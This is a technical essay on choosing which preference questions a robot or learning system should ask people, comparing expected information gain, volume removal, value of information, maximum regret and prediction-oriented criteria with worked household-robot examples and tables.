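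To put numbers on this, suppose that the reward falls by one point for every metre per second away from the favourite speed, and that the owner answers by the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1:

| Speeds offered (m/s) | Chance of choosing the slower | Volume removal | EIG in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 or 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
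| 0 or 4 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Under volume removal, the first three questions are equally good and the fourth is the worst. Under EIG, asking about 2 or 8 m/s is expected to yield about a hundred times as much information as asking about 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, and the lopsided question about 0 or 4 m/s is also decent.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search. The score has many local peaks, some of them at informative questions, and a program looking for the best pair usually got stuck on a local peak before it found the useless global optimum.

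They present the ease of EIG's questions as a consequence of its discount for answer noise, with no separate bonus for easiness.

### Simulated users and real ones

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: an abstract system with six state variables, a car on a road with one other vehicle, a machine that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task, they simulated 100 users, each with randomly drawn reward weights. They measured success by *alignment*, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and draws from the posterior, which equals one when every draw points in the same direction as the true weights.

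The robot learned faster with EIG than with volume removal on all four tasks. The simulated users also chose the lower-reward option far less often with EIG than with volume removal, but only slightly less often than with random pairs. These users chose by the same formula that the robot assumed, so the simulations show how EIG performs when the response model is correct.

In the user study, 15 participants answered questions about the simulated car and the tossing machine, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. Each first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. After every question, they rated how easy it had been to choose on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

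Participants found the EIG questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart. EIG largely avoided such pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for the car and the tossing machine. At the end, participants in these two settings compared the behaviour each learned reward function would produce, and significantly preferred the one learned with EIG (p < 0.05). The Fetch robot had no final test because computing its best trajectories would have taken too long.

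The study is good evidence that ignoring answer noise produces bad questions and eventually worse behaviour, but it is weaker evidence for EIG in general. The samples were small, and EIG was compared with a score that can't distinguish good questions from meaningless ones. People never answered random pairs, so the human results don't show how much of the benefit came from choosing questions at all. The participants had also just ranked the features, so they were probably more consistent than most people.

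### Letting people answer "about equal"

Forced to choose between options they can't separate, people guess. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested a third answer, "About Equal". They write Δ for the reward difference R(A) − R(B), and add a parameter δ for the smallest difference that a person perceives:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − Δ))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + Δ))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

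With δ = 0, the third answer, "about equal", has zero probability and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. With δ = 1, the value in most of their experiments, a person choosing between two options with equal rewards says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. When the rewards differ by three points, the chance of "about equal" falls to 10%.

EIG needs no modification to allow a tie as a third answer, since the sum over answers just gains a term. For the household robot's 0.9/0.1 pair, the third answer lowers the chance of a wrong choice from 10% to 4%, because an owner who would have chosen wrongly now usually declares a tie. It also raises the pair's EIG from 0.53 to 0.58 bits. The third answer helps volume removal even more, because two identical options no longer make all the answers equally likely and so no longer get the top score. EIG still learned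 faster in every simulation.

A tie is also direct evidence that the two rewards are close. When Bıyık and colleagues discarded the "about equal" answers, learning slowed on three of the four tasks and hardly changed on the abstract one. In another test, each simulated user had a different δ. Knowing δ helped the robot, but three-way questions worked better than forced choices even when it didn't know δ.

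### When to stop asking

Every question takes some of the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a cost c from the EIG of each question and let the robot stop when even the best question has an EIG below c. The cost has to be in bits, so somebody must decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth. To set c in their experiments, they found the cost that would have ended the questioning when alignment levelled off, averaged it over 100 simulated users, and applied the average to 100 new simulated users. With this cost, the rule came close to the highest achievable total of information minus cost.

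They also offer a proof that the rule is optimal. Several future answers together give at most the sum of the information each would give alone, so if no question is worth its cost now, no list of questions is worth its total cost.

This argument covers lists written in advance, whereas the robot can choose each question based on earlier answers. Suppose it is 99% sure that its owner is of an ordinary type, the remaining 1% is spread evenly over 16 unusual types, and the answers are always accurate. The most informative question, whether the owner is ordinary, has an EIG of 0.081 bits. If the robot subtracts 0.09 bits for each question it asks, it stops under the rule. But there is a 1% chance that the owner is unusual, and four more questions that yield a full bit each would then identify the type. When those questions are included, asking has an expected net gain of 0.027 bits. The rule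 can therefore end the questioning too early when a rare answer would let the robot learn much more from later questions.

### How much is lost by choosing one question at a time

The 2019 paper makes a similar argument, with a theorem that greedy selection obtains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence of questions if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many. To be sure of getting 90% of that information, the robot would need to ask 2.3 times as many questions as an ideal planner.

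The theorem depends on *submodularity*. Golovin and Krause (2010) explain this as diminishing returns: adding an element to a small set helps more than adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. A well-known result from 1978 is that greedy selection is near-optimal for any score with this property.

Information has diminishing returns on average over the possible answers, but the robot chooses its next question after hearing one particular answer, which can make a question more informative than it was before. When the household robot is 90% sure that its owner is brisk, asking about the 0.9/0.1 pair would yield an expected 0.21 bits. If the owner gives the answer typical of a roomy person, the probability falls to 50%, and asking about the same pair again would yield an expected 0.53 bits. To extend the 1978 result to questions chosen in this way, theorists use *adaptive submodularity*,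 which requires that a question's expected benefit never rise, whatever the answers so far. In a 2020 journal article, Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that EIG lacks this property and has no theoretical guarantee. Volume removal does have one, but they add that it is little indication of how well the robot learns.

Greedy selection does have a weaker guarantee. After k questions, it has collected, on average, at least 63% as much information as the best list of k questions fixed in advance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, answers are independent once the reward function is known, so the information still to be gained from the list is never more than the sum of its questions' separate gains. At least one question on the list must then offer at least 1/k of that information, and the greedy choice is at least as good. Each greedy question therefore removes at least 1/k of the expected shortfall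 relative to the list, leaving less than 37% of it after k questions. The guarantee doesn't cover comparisons with a planner that adapts its questions to the answers, which may do much better than any fixed list.

The strongest guarantees comparing greedy selection with adaptive planners assume answers without noise. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives the best known bound for that case. If p_min is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis, greedy selection needs on average at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan. For 1,000 equally likely reward functions that factor is 7.9, which is a weak guarantee for someone paying for the answers. The bound also gets worse as p_min shrinks. *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization* (Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues,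 2024) cites a 1985 construction in which the factor is at least a sixteenth of the number of hypotheses.

A counterexample by Golovin and colleagues, which translates easily to preference learning, shows that noise can make EIG maximisation perform much worse. Suppose there are 1,024 possible types of owner, and ten precise questions would identify the type, one binary digit at a time. But there is a one-half probability that the owner has the two answer buttons mixed up for the whole session. Until the robot knows whether they are mixed up, the answers to the precise questions give it no information about the type. A control question such as "press A if you can read this" would reveal whether they are mixed up, but its answer alone gives no information about the type either. The only questions with a positive EIG about the type are slow ones of the form "are you type 37?", whose answers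 don't depend on the buttons. A robot that maximises EIG about the type asks more than 500 of these on average, while a planner asks the control question and then the ten precise ones, 11 in all.

The problem arises when a hidden variable affects many answers at once. The basic Bradley–Terry model has no such variable, because the noise in each answer is independent. Real people may well have them, such as a misunderstanding of the instructions that lasts all afternoon. If the robot includes the button mix-up among the things it is trying to learn, the control question provides a full bit of information and the problem disappears, but the designer has to think of the hidden variable first.

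Golovin and colleagues propose a different score, EC², that avoids this problem. It takes all pairs of hypotheses that belong to different types and scores a question by the share of pairs in which the answer rules out at least one member. In the example, the control question eliminates half of the hypotheses and so scores three quarters, while a slow question has an expected score of well under one per cent. EC² is adaptively submodular and has a guarantee of 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1. *Near-optimal Bayesian active learning with correlated and noisy tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2017) develops a related score that also allows for dependence between answers, and tests it successfully on tasks including pairwise comparisons.

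Worst cases of this kind may be rare in practice. Golovin and colleagues simulated people choosing between pairs of lotteries, using a logistic response model, and tried to identify which of four economic theories described each person, a task close to preference learning. Information gain beat random questions, while maximum entropy sampling and two other common scores did worse than random. A fast approximation to EC² beat information gain when the theories' parameters were known, but did marginally worse when they were uncertain.

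Chattopadhyay and colleagues offer an explanation for why greedy selection usually works. They assume that the robot can always find a question whose predicted answer is not too far from 50–50, say between 30% and 70%, and that every answer has the same chance of being flipped by noise. The average number of questions is then at most

H / [h(0.7) − h(flip rate)]

where H is the initial entropy. For 1,000 equally likely reward functions and a flip rate of 10%, this comes to 24 questions. With perfectly even splits it would be 19, so greedy selection loses little.

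For comparisons, the problem is the assumption of a constant flip rate. People are most often wrong on near-ties, which EIG increasingly selects as learning proceeds. At a flip rate of 30%, the denominator is zero and the bound is infinite. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) uses a different argument to reach a compatible result, that greedy selection is near-optimal even when repeating a question only repeats the error, provided that a measure of the noise's separability is large enough. When separability is too low, greedy selection can fail to find the informative questions. For measurements with Gaussian noise, *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (Liu, Chong and Scharf, 2012) gives conditions under which greedy selection is exactly optimal and cases in which it provably isn't.

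### Easy according to the model

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method's main limit is the accuracy of the robot's model of the person, which it uses to identify easy questions. In the Bradley–Terry model, a question is easy when β times the reward difference is large. Suppose the designer of the plate-clearing robot had set β to 50 instead of 1. The choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s would then appear almost effortless. Its EIG would be 0.99 bits, practically the same as for the choice between 2 and 8 m/s, and the robot might well ask the question the method was designed to avoid.

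Even with the right β, the model leaves out much of what makes a choice hard. Two pairs with the same reward difference are equally easy under the model, even if one pair differs only in speed and the other in speed, height and distance. In some of their stopping experiments, Bıyık and colleagues used a cost that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature, reasoning that people may find these easier to interpret. They suggest the same cost when a designer wants to make questions easier.

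## The case for asking only what would change the system's behaviour

A robot acts on its estimate of the reward function, and many reward functions would lead it to do exactly the same thing. Learning which of these is the true one doesn't help its owner. That information still counts fully towards a question's EIG, because EIG weights every bit of information equally, whichever parameter it is about.

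Suppose a household robot must choose between bringing breakfast at seven and at nine. The right choice depends only on whether the owner minds being woken early. Choosing correctly is worth 1 and choosing wrongly is worth 0. The robot is also unsure about ten other attributes of the owner that don't affect what it should do, such as favourite mug colour, which is irrelevant because every mug in the house is white. Each of the eleven attributes has two equally likely values. People know their favourite colours, so answers about those ten are right 95% of the time, but answers about early waking vary with how the owner slept and are right only 80% of the time.

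A question about waking has an EIG of 1 − h(0.8) = 0.278 bits, and a question about any of the ten others has 1 − h(0.95) = 0.714 bits. Asking about the same mug colour again would yield only 0.167 bits, so the robot asks about each of the ten once before it asks about waking. If the owner will answer only ten questions, the robot gains 7.1 bits of information but still has only a 50% chance of being right about breakfast. Nine questions about waking would have raised that chance to 98%, provided the owner's errors were independent.

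Discounting for answer noise gives EIG an advantage over volume removal, but it does harm here. It steers the robot towards questions about mugs, because the owner can answer them clearly, even though the answers would not change what the robot does.

### The value of information

An alternative is to score a question by how much better the system expects to act after hearing the answer. This is the *value of information*:

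VOI = Σ_answers P(answer) × max_a E[R(a) | answer] − max_a E[R(a)]

Here a is an action the system could take, and E[R(a)] is its expected reward. Without a question, either breakfast plan has an expected reward of 0.5. If the robot asks one question about waking and follows the answer, it is right 80% of the time, so the question is worth 0.3. A question about mugs is worth 0, as is any question where the same plan would have the highest expected reward whatever the answer.

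The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied it to questions about what people want, using prenatal testing as the example. A woman can choose either of two tests, which carry different risks of miscarriage, or no test. Doctors had commonly recommended testing to every woman over 35, although the right choice depends heavily on how she feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. The model had 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one.

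Each question offered a choice between some outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the answer shows whether the woman values the outcome above or below p. The expected reward of a strategy is a straight line when plotted against the value of one outcome, and Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable p always lies where two strategies' lines cross. If the lines for "test" and "don't test" cross at 0.6, the program should ask whether the outcome is worth more or less than 0.6. If no lines cross, no question about that outcome can change the advice.

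The program stopped once the expected loss from following its current advice fell below a threshold. With 51 sets of values that researchers had earlier collected from pregnant women, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss from following its advice was then 0.01 to 0.04. A stricter threshold raised the average number of questions to between 5.9 and 9.0 and cut the average loss to at most 0.015. Some individual losses were much larger, including one of 0.28 under the looser threshold. The questions were also fairly easy. People make most mistakes when p is near the point at which they would be indifferent, and over the first twenty questions p was on average 0.21 away from that point.

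VOI is measured in units of reward, so a designer can compare it directly with the penalty for asking a question. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that even relevant information may barely improve a decision, and that a system can ignore such information if the penalty for obtaining it outweighs the improvement.

In the breakfast example, the robot is 80% sure of its plan after the first answer. If a second answer agrees with the first, it keeps that plan. If the second contradicts the first, the two plans are tied and it has no reason to switch. Neither answer would improve its choice, so the VOI of a second question is zero, although its EIG is 0.182 bits. Two further questions would together raise the chance of the right plan from 80% to 89.6%, but a robot that looks only one step ahead will never ask them. Boutilier plans whole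 sequences of questions, which removes the problem in principle, but Chajewska and colleagues call the full calculation intractable and look only one step ahead.

### Recommendations that double as questions

Even one step takes a lot of computation, because the system has to find the best action again for every possible answer to every candidate question. Questions of the form "which of these do you prefer?" allow a shortcut. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) showed that the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask about.

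A set of options has a value as a recommendation, which is the expected reward of the option the person takes from it, and a value as a query, which is the expected reward of what the system would recommend after observing that choice. One would expect these values to differ, since a shopkeeper who wants to learn about a customer might have to display things that nobody is likely to buy.

The household robot's two trajectories from earlier were A, which earns 9 from a brisk owner and 6 from a roomy one, and B, which earns 6 and 9. A third trajectory, C, is a compromise at 0.85 m/s and 0.85 metres, and earns 8.5 from either owner. If the robot can offer only one trajectory, it should offer C. If it can offer two and the owner always picks the better one, A and B are worth 9, whereas A and C are worth 8.75. But as a query, A and C are also worth 9, because when a roomy owner picks C over A,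 the robot learns that the owner is roomy and switches to B.

The proof replaces each option in a set with whatever the system would recommend if the person chose that option. The new set's value as a recommendation is at least as high as the old set's value as a query, so no query can be worth more than the best recommendation set. Repeating the replacement until nothing changes also gives a fast search, though it can stop at a set that isn't quite the best. For a catalogue of 506 products, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, report two weeks for the exact calculation and 0.05 seconds for the search.

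The best recommendation is still the best query if people err at a constant rate, but it is only close to the best query if they err according to the Bradley–Terry model. Noise also makes some queries better than others that would look equally good without it. With β = 1, asking about A and B has a VOI of 0.36, while asking about A and C has a VOI of only 0.06, because a brisk owner hardly notices the half-point difference between A and C.

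Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) state the difference from EIG in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*: "we do not attempt to reduce utility uncertainty for its own sake". A later criterion, *qEUBO* (2023), scores a pair by the expected reward of its better option. With moderate Bradley–Terry noise and up to 150 comparisons, it outperformed its competitors on all but one test problem.

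### Maximum regret

A robot's options are all the paths it could take, and nobody can list them. Nils Wilde, Dana Kulić and Stephen Smith therefore look only at paths that would be best for somebody. Their *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* defines the regret of a path as the share of the achievable reward that the owner loses by getting it:

regret of P under w = 1 − R(P; w) / (highest reward achievable under w)

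The robot then chooses its question as follows:

1. Draw a set of weight vectors and find the best path for each.
2. For every two weight vectors, add up the regret of each one's best path under the other.
3. Multiply the sum by the posterior probabilities of both vectors.
4. Show the owner the two paths with the highest product.

The brisk and roomy weight vectors have best paths A and B, respectively. Each regret is 1 − 6/9, so the two add up to 0.67, and the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.17. Two weight vectors that differ only over mugs have the same best path, so their score is zero and the robot never asks a question to tell them apart.

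Many different weights can lead to the same behaviour. In a driving simulator with four features, Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared each with a fixed target. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered at a few values, even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously.

Simulated users then answered ten questions at a time, chosen either by maximum regret or by the EIG method of *Asking Easy Questions*. With four features, the two methods produced about equally good behaviour, even though EIG estimated the weights more accurately. With more features, EIG led at first but improved little after the sixth question and ended with a median path error of about 5%, while the error for maximum regret was close to zero by the eighth. The gap was largest when a mobile robot had to learn which of 18 areas of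 a building to use or avoid. Maximum regret found the right route in nearly every trial within five questions, while EIG still had a mean error of about 15% after eight.

| Task | Correct answers, EIG | Correct answers, maximum regret | Correlation of path error with error in new situations | Correlation of weight error with error in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | 84% | 94% | 0.92 | 0.28 |
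| Driving, more features | 92% | 96% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile robot | 99% | 99% | none | none |

The left half of the table weakens the claim that EIG's questions are unusually easy. Users also rarely pick the wrong path when the two on offer are best for very different people, because such paths differ a lot in reward. Studies of EIG had mostly measured success by how close the learned weights came to the true ones, and the right half shows that, for driving, this is a poor guide to how the car behaves when traffic changes. EIG also has evidence from people, since participants in the 2019 user study preferred the behaviour it had learned, whereas Wilde and colleagues had no human participants.

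Their method also needs a planner that can find the best path for any weights. In the driving tasks the planner sometimes failed, and they had to patch its results with paths drawn in advance. In the mobile robot task, EIG did very badly when choosing from random routes, so they had it choose from the same 5 to 32 good routes as maximum regret. Part of maximum regret's apparent advantage may come from better candidates rather than a better criterion for choosing among them.

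### Information about which policy is better

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) uses information gain to find out which *policy*, or rule for acting, has the highest *return*, the total reward it collects. In the paper's example, a robot gathers food for someone whose tastes are unknown. It has time for only four steps, and two routes look promising. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends only on whether the person prefers the apple or the corn. The robot needs two questions to choose, while a method that learns all the tastes equally well needs four.

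The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw reward functions from the posterior and compute a good policy for each.
2. Find the two policies, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer has the highest mutual information with that difference, G(π₁) − G(π₂).

Lindner and colleagues found two problems with choosing questions for the information they give about which policy is best. A distribution over all possible policies is intractable, and the robot would waste questions on separating policies that are almost equally good. With a Gaussian process and suitable kinds of question, their method has two simple steps. It finds the two policies whose difference has the largest variance, then asks the question that would leave the smallest variance in that difference.

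The clearest result comes from two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement, so these were numerical ratings and not comparisons. After 20 ratings, the learned policies fell short of the ideal by these amounts:

| How the robot chose its questions | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
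| Information about the difference in return | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions for their expected information about the reward function did slightly worse than choosing them at random. This method spread its questions over the whole corridor, including stretches the robot didn't need to learn about yet. Ratings with constant noise are a hard test for the method, though, because its discount for noisy answers makes no difference when every answer is equally noisy.

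The advantage shrinks with comparisons. In the driving simulator, the method differed little from ordinary information gain. On eight standard simulated movement tasks, with 1,400 comparisons of clips and a neural network as the reward model, it learned faster on average. It clearly won on some of these tasks, but tied on others and did worse than random questions on a few. In the corridor, it took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the alternatives, mostly because the robot had to keep finding new policies.

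### Deciding what counts as the same reward function

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer say when two reward functions are as good as equal. The designer supplies an *alignment metric* f(w, w′), which is high when w and w′ agree on whatever matters. Since the true reward function is unknown, the system can't measure its agreement with that. It looks instead for the question after which two random draws from the posterior should agree most with each other:

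score = Σ_answers E[P(answer | w) × P(answer | w′) × f(w, w′)] / P(answer)

Both w and w′ are drawn from the *current* posterior. An answer multiplies each draw's weight by P(answer | w) / P(answer), so a pair of draws has two such factors, and averaging over the answers cancels one of the two denominators. The system can therefore reuse the same draws for every candidate question, though it has to go through all 10,000 pairs if there are 100 draws.

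For breakfast, let f be 1 if two reward functions favour the same plan and 0 if they don't. Two random draws agree half the time. After one answer about waking they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and after an answer about mugs they still agree half the time. The four criteria compare as follows:

| Criterion | First question about waking | Question about mugs | Second question about waking |
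|---|---|---|---|
| EIG about all attributes (bits) | 0.278 | 0.714 | 0.182 |
| Value of information, one step ahead | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Information about the difference in payoff (bits) | 0.278 | 0 | 0.182 |
| Rise in the agreement of two draws | 0.18 | 0 | 0.085 |

Only EIG prefers mugs, and only the one-step value of information gives up after one answer.

Ellis and colleagues tried three metrics for comparing reward functions. The first measures whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a chosen list of questions. The second, EPIC distance, ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. The third compares the relative weight that two reward functions give to each trajectory in a chosen set. The listed questions and trajectories can come from the setting where the robot will eventually work, so the system can ask people questions in one setting to prepare for acting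 in another.

In all three experiments, the system had to use what it had learned in a setting that differed from the one it learned in. In an artificial task, ten of the 15 features were distributed differently in the new setting. In a simulated feeding task, the system learned where to hold the spoon by asking about one make of robot arm and then had to guide another. In the language task, it learned from comparisons of comments on a Reddit forum for questions to vets and then had to judge comments from one on philosophy. The new criteria beat EIG in all three. Ellis and colleagues report an improvement of up to 85% in learning rewards that transfer well to new domains, but they don't tie this best case to a particular experiment.

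The tests favoured the new criteria. Every test moved the system to a new domain, a change that EIG cannot account for in advance. Success was measured by the same metrics that the new criteria maximise, which gives them an advantage, although they usually also won on each other's metrics. In the language task, the criterion that predicts answers beat the trajectory criterion on the trajectory criterion's own measure. The users were simulated, and their answers matched the true reward about 95% of the time.

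### Information about predictions

The same objection has come up in ordinary classification, where there are far more experiments. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, measure how much one label tells the system about another, drawn at random from the cases it will face in use:

EPIG(x) = average over targets x\* of I(label of x; label of x\*)

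They call this *expected predictive information gain*. In preference learning, x would be the pair being shown and x\* a pair the system might later have to judge. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the score to MacKay's 1992 work on EIG.

In an example from Bickford Smith and colleagues, someone wants to know the values of a random curve between 0 and 1, but measures it at the points M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, there are more measurements, and they are farther from that interval. The information they give about the whole curve goes to infinity, while the information they give about the part between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

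On an artificial two-class problem with a pool of 100,000 points, BALD did far worse than random selection because it kept choosing points at the extreme edges. Larger pools made this worse because they contained more unusual points. EPIG performed well on this problem, and it also had a large lead over BALD when the system had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and the pool contained all ten digits. On three standard datasets, it matched or beat BALD. Houlsby and colleagues had found no such advantage for a method that knew the test points in advance, probably because their pools were smaller and cleaner.

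EPIG needs a sensible choice of targets. If the robot's targets are all questions about waking, a question about waking scores 0.096 bits and one about mugs scores zero. If the targets are drawn evenly from all eleven attributes, the waking question scores 0.009 and the mug question 0.050, so the robot goes back to asking about mugs. With the digits, drawing targets from the pool worked almost as well as knowing the real ones, perhaps because images of different digits have much in common, unlike questions about mugs and waking.

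Researchers have since applied the idea to other kinds of model. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) uses it for estimating the effects of treatments. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies it to large pretrained models for tabular data. The method computes the score without a posterior over parameters, by adding each possible label to the model's input and measuring how the target prediction changes. The score is zero exactly when no label would change that prediction.

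Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, go further, arguing that the measure of uncertainty should match how the task scores mistakes. Entropy suits tasks that penalise badly calibrated probabilities. For tasks that score only whether the top answer is right, they recommend a measure that is zero whenever all plausible models agree on the top answer, however much their confidence differs. In their image experiments, choosing examples with this measure took the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy, while mutual information was best for detecting unfamiliar kinds of images.

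Their measure may not carry over well to preferences. In the earlier household robot example, a brisk owner picks trajectory A over B 99% of the time, and a roomy owner does so 60% of the time. Both favour A, so the measure scores the question zero. Yet the answer "B" would make the robot 98% sure that its owner is roomy, which would change how it moves through every room in the house. An image classifier can score each image by disagreement about that image alone, but a robot asks about one pair of trajectories mainly to learn about others.

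### The reply from information gain

Much of this can be read as an attempt to improve EIG rather than replace it. Lindner and colleagues maximise information gain about a difference in return, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* describes predictive information gain as an EIG whose target is the future labels. Ellis and colleagues show that ordinary EIG is a special case of their own criterion, with f set to the logarithm of the posterior probability of w. This is a stretch, as they partly admit, because such an f changes with every answer and doesn't compare w with anything. All of them reject the full parameter vector as the thing to learn about.

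That choice is easier to defend when the system will have many uses. The ten attributes are irrelevant to breakfast in a house with white mugs, but they may matter elsewhere. Suppose each has some chance of deciding a later choice worth as much as breakfast. An answer that is right 95% of the time raises the payoff of that later choice from 0.5 to 0.95, a gain of 0.45. Asking about mugs before waking is then the better policy if the chance is above two in three. The defence fails for a robot with a single job and many parameters that don't affect it.

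The critics' own results support this. Lindner and colleagues concede that their method may not be best for learning a reward function that has to work in other environments. In Wilde's building, doing well on one route did not predict doing well on another, because each route crossed only some of the areas. A robot that had asked only about areas on the first route would have had to start again for the second. Someone who does know which features matter can also keep using EIG and apply it only to those features.

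The benefit of asking only about behaviour also depends on how closely the model's predictions are linked. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that in linear models, learning the parameters usually improves all the predictions together, and much work on robot preferences uses linear models with a handful of features. This fits the results from the driving simulator, where the gap was small with four features and grew when Wilde and colleagues added more. The case for measuring information about behaviour is much stronger in neural networks, which have many redundant parameters.

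Maximum regret and the method of Lindner and colleagues also require computing a good policy for each of many sampled reward functions. This takes little computation for a robot on a known map, but for a chatbot it could mean a training run for every sample. The criterion of Ellis and colleagues avoids planning by comparing reward functions on a fixed set of examples, but they had not yet extended it to reward models as large as deep networks. When planning would take too much computation, or nobody can say what the system will be used for, choosing questions for their information about the parameters remains a defensible default.

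An experiment with real people could settle much of this. Participants would answer questions chosen by EIG, by a behaviour-based criterion and at random, all from the same list of candidate pairs so that no method had better candidates. They would then judge the learned behaviour on the task the designers intended and on several others the designers hadn't been told about. If the behaviour-based criterion did best on the undisclosed tasks as well, there would be little reason to learn every parameter. If it did best only on the intended task, the choice of method would depend on how well the designers can predict what the robot will have to do.

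## The case for fitting questions to what people can perceive and attend to

The criteria so far all assume that the person can judge the pair of options shown. A question can perfectly separate the candidate reward functions and bear directly on what the robot does next, but still be worthless if the person can't see the difference between the options, can't make sense of one of them, or is looking at something else. EIG is lower for hard questions only to the extent that the response model predicts the difficulty, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts it from the difference in reward alone. On this third view, designers should start with what people can see, understand and keep in mind, and look for informative questions within those limits.

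### Pictures halfway between a 5 and a 7

Baum and Lang's 1992 experiment with unreadable characters is the standard warning against asking questions people can't interpret. Bary (2015), in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, quotes the original paper and describes a different task from the one in Settles's account.

The algorithm starts with images of two different digits, say a 5 and a 7, and considers the straight line between them in image space, along which the 5 gradually changes into the 7. It uses binary search to find the point where a viewer stops seeing a 5, asking first about the middle of the line, then about the middle of whichever half contains the switch, and so on.

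If people switched from "5" to "7" at an exact point on the line, EIG would choose questions whose answers each gave a full bit of information. But suppose people see only a blur and guess in a stretch around the switch that covers a fifth of the line. After about three answers, nearly every further question falls inside that stretch, and the answers are random.

Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes if the images flashed up one at a time, so they let people slide through the images with a mouse and click where the digit was on the edge of being recognisable. The results were still poor. Three ordinary methods that learned from extra labelled examples did better, and so did a baseline that asked people nothing and cut the line in half at right angles. Only a randomly tilted cut through the midpoint did worse. Baum and Lang suggested that finding the boundary was beyond human ability.

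Bary thinks other researchers concluded too much from this, because looking for the point where something stops being recognisable is an unnatural task, and better ones are easy to think of. One remedy, which Bary takes from earlier theoretical work, is to limit the learner's queries to slightly altered versions of real examples, such as a sentence with one word changed. In Bary's own experiment, people judging the sentiment of tweets gave a little more information than a label, in a form that resembled such small changes, and the classifier did better with fewer examples.

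Small alterations work less well for comparisons. A real trajectory and a slightly altered copy will both look natural, but the owner may not be able to tell them apart.

In robotics, the equivalent of the blur is a motion that nobody would want. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) created candidate trajectories by randomly bending a direct path between two positions of a robot arm. Running such arbitrary motions on a real arm is unsafe. A safety filter would remove the dangerous ones, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour, and a reward model trained without examples of bad behaviour tends to rate it too highly. Merker and colleagues therefore showed people the motions in simulation.

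### Pairs too alike and pairs too different

People struggle to choose between things that are nearly identical. According to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026), people also struggle when the two things have almost nothing in common. For example, someone shopping for a city bike may have no consistent preference between a tandem and a motocross bike.

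To capture both difficulties, they represent a person's taste as an ideal point in a space of items, much as Canal and colleagues do. Let D(p) and D(q) be the squared distances from the ideal point to items p and q. The usual response model, a form of Bradley–Terry, is

P(chooses p) = σ(k × [D(q) − D(p)])

where k sets how reliable the person is. Their *confidence-aware* model is

P(chooses p) = σ([D(q) − D(p)] / (s × √(D(p)² + D(q)²)))

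where s sets how noisy the person is. The denominator follows from an assumption that people judge each squared distance with an error proportional to its size, so opinions about items far from the ideal are vague.

To see how this changes the choice of question, take the plate-clearing robot that is learning how fast its owner wants it to reach. Suppose it has narrowed the owner's favourite speed to either 4 or 6 m/s, with equal probability. With k = 0.25 and s = 0.3, the two models score four pairs like this:

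| Speeds offered (m/s) | Chance of choosing the nearer, usual model | EIG in bits, usual model | Chance of choosing the nearer, confidence-aware | EIG in bits, confidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 0.52 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 0 or 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

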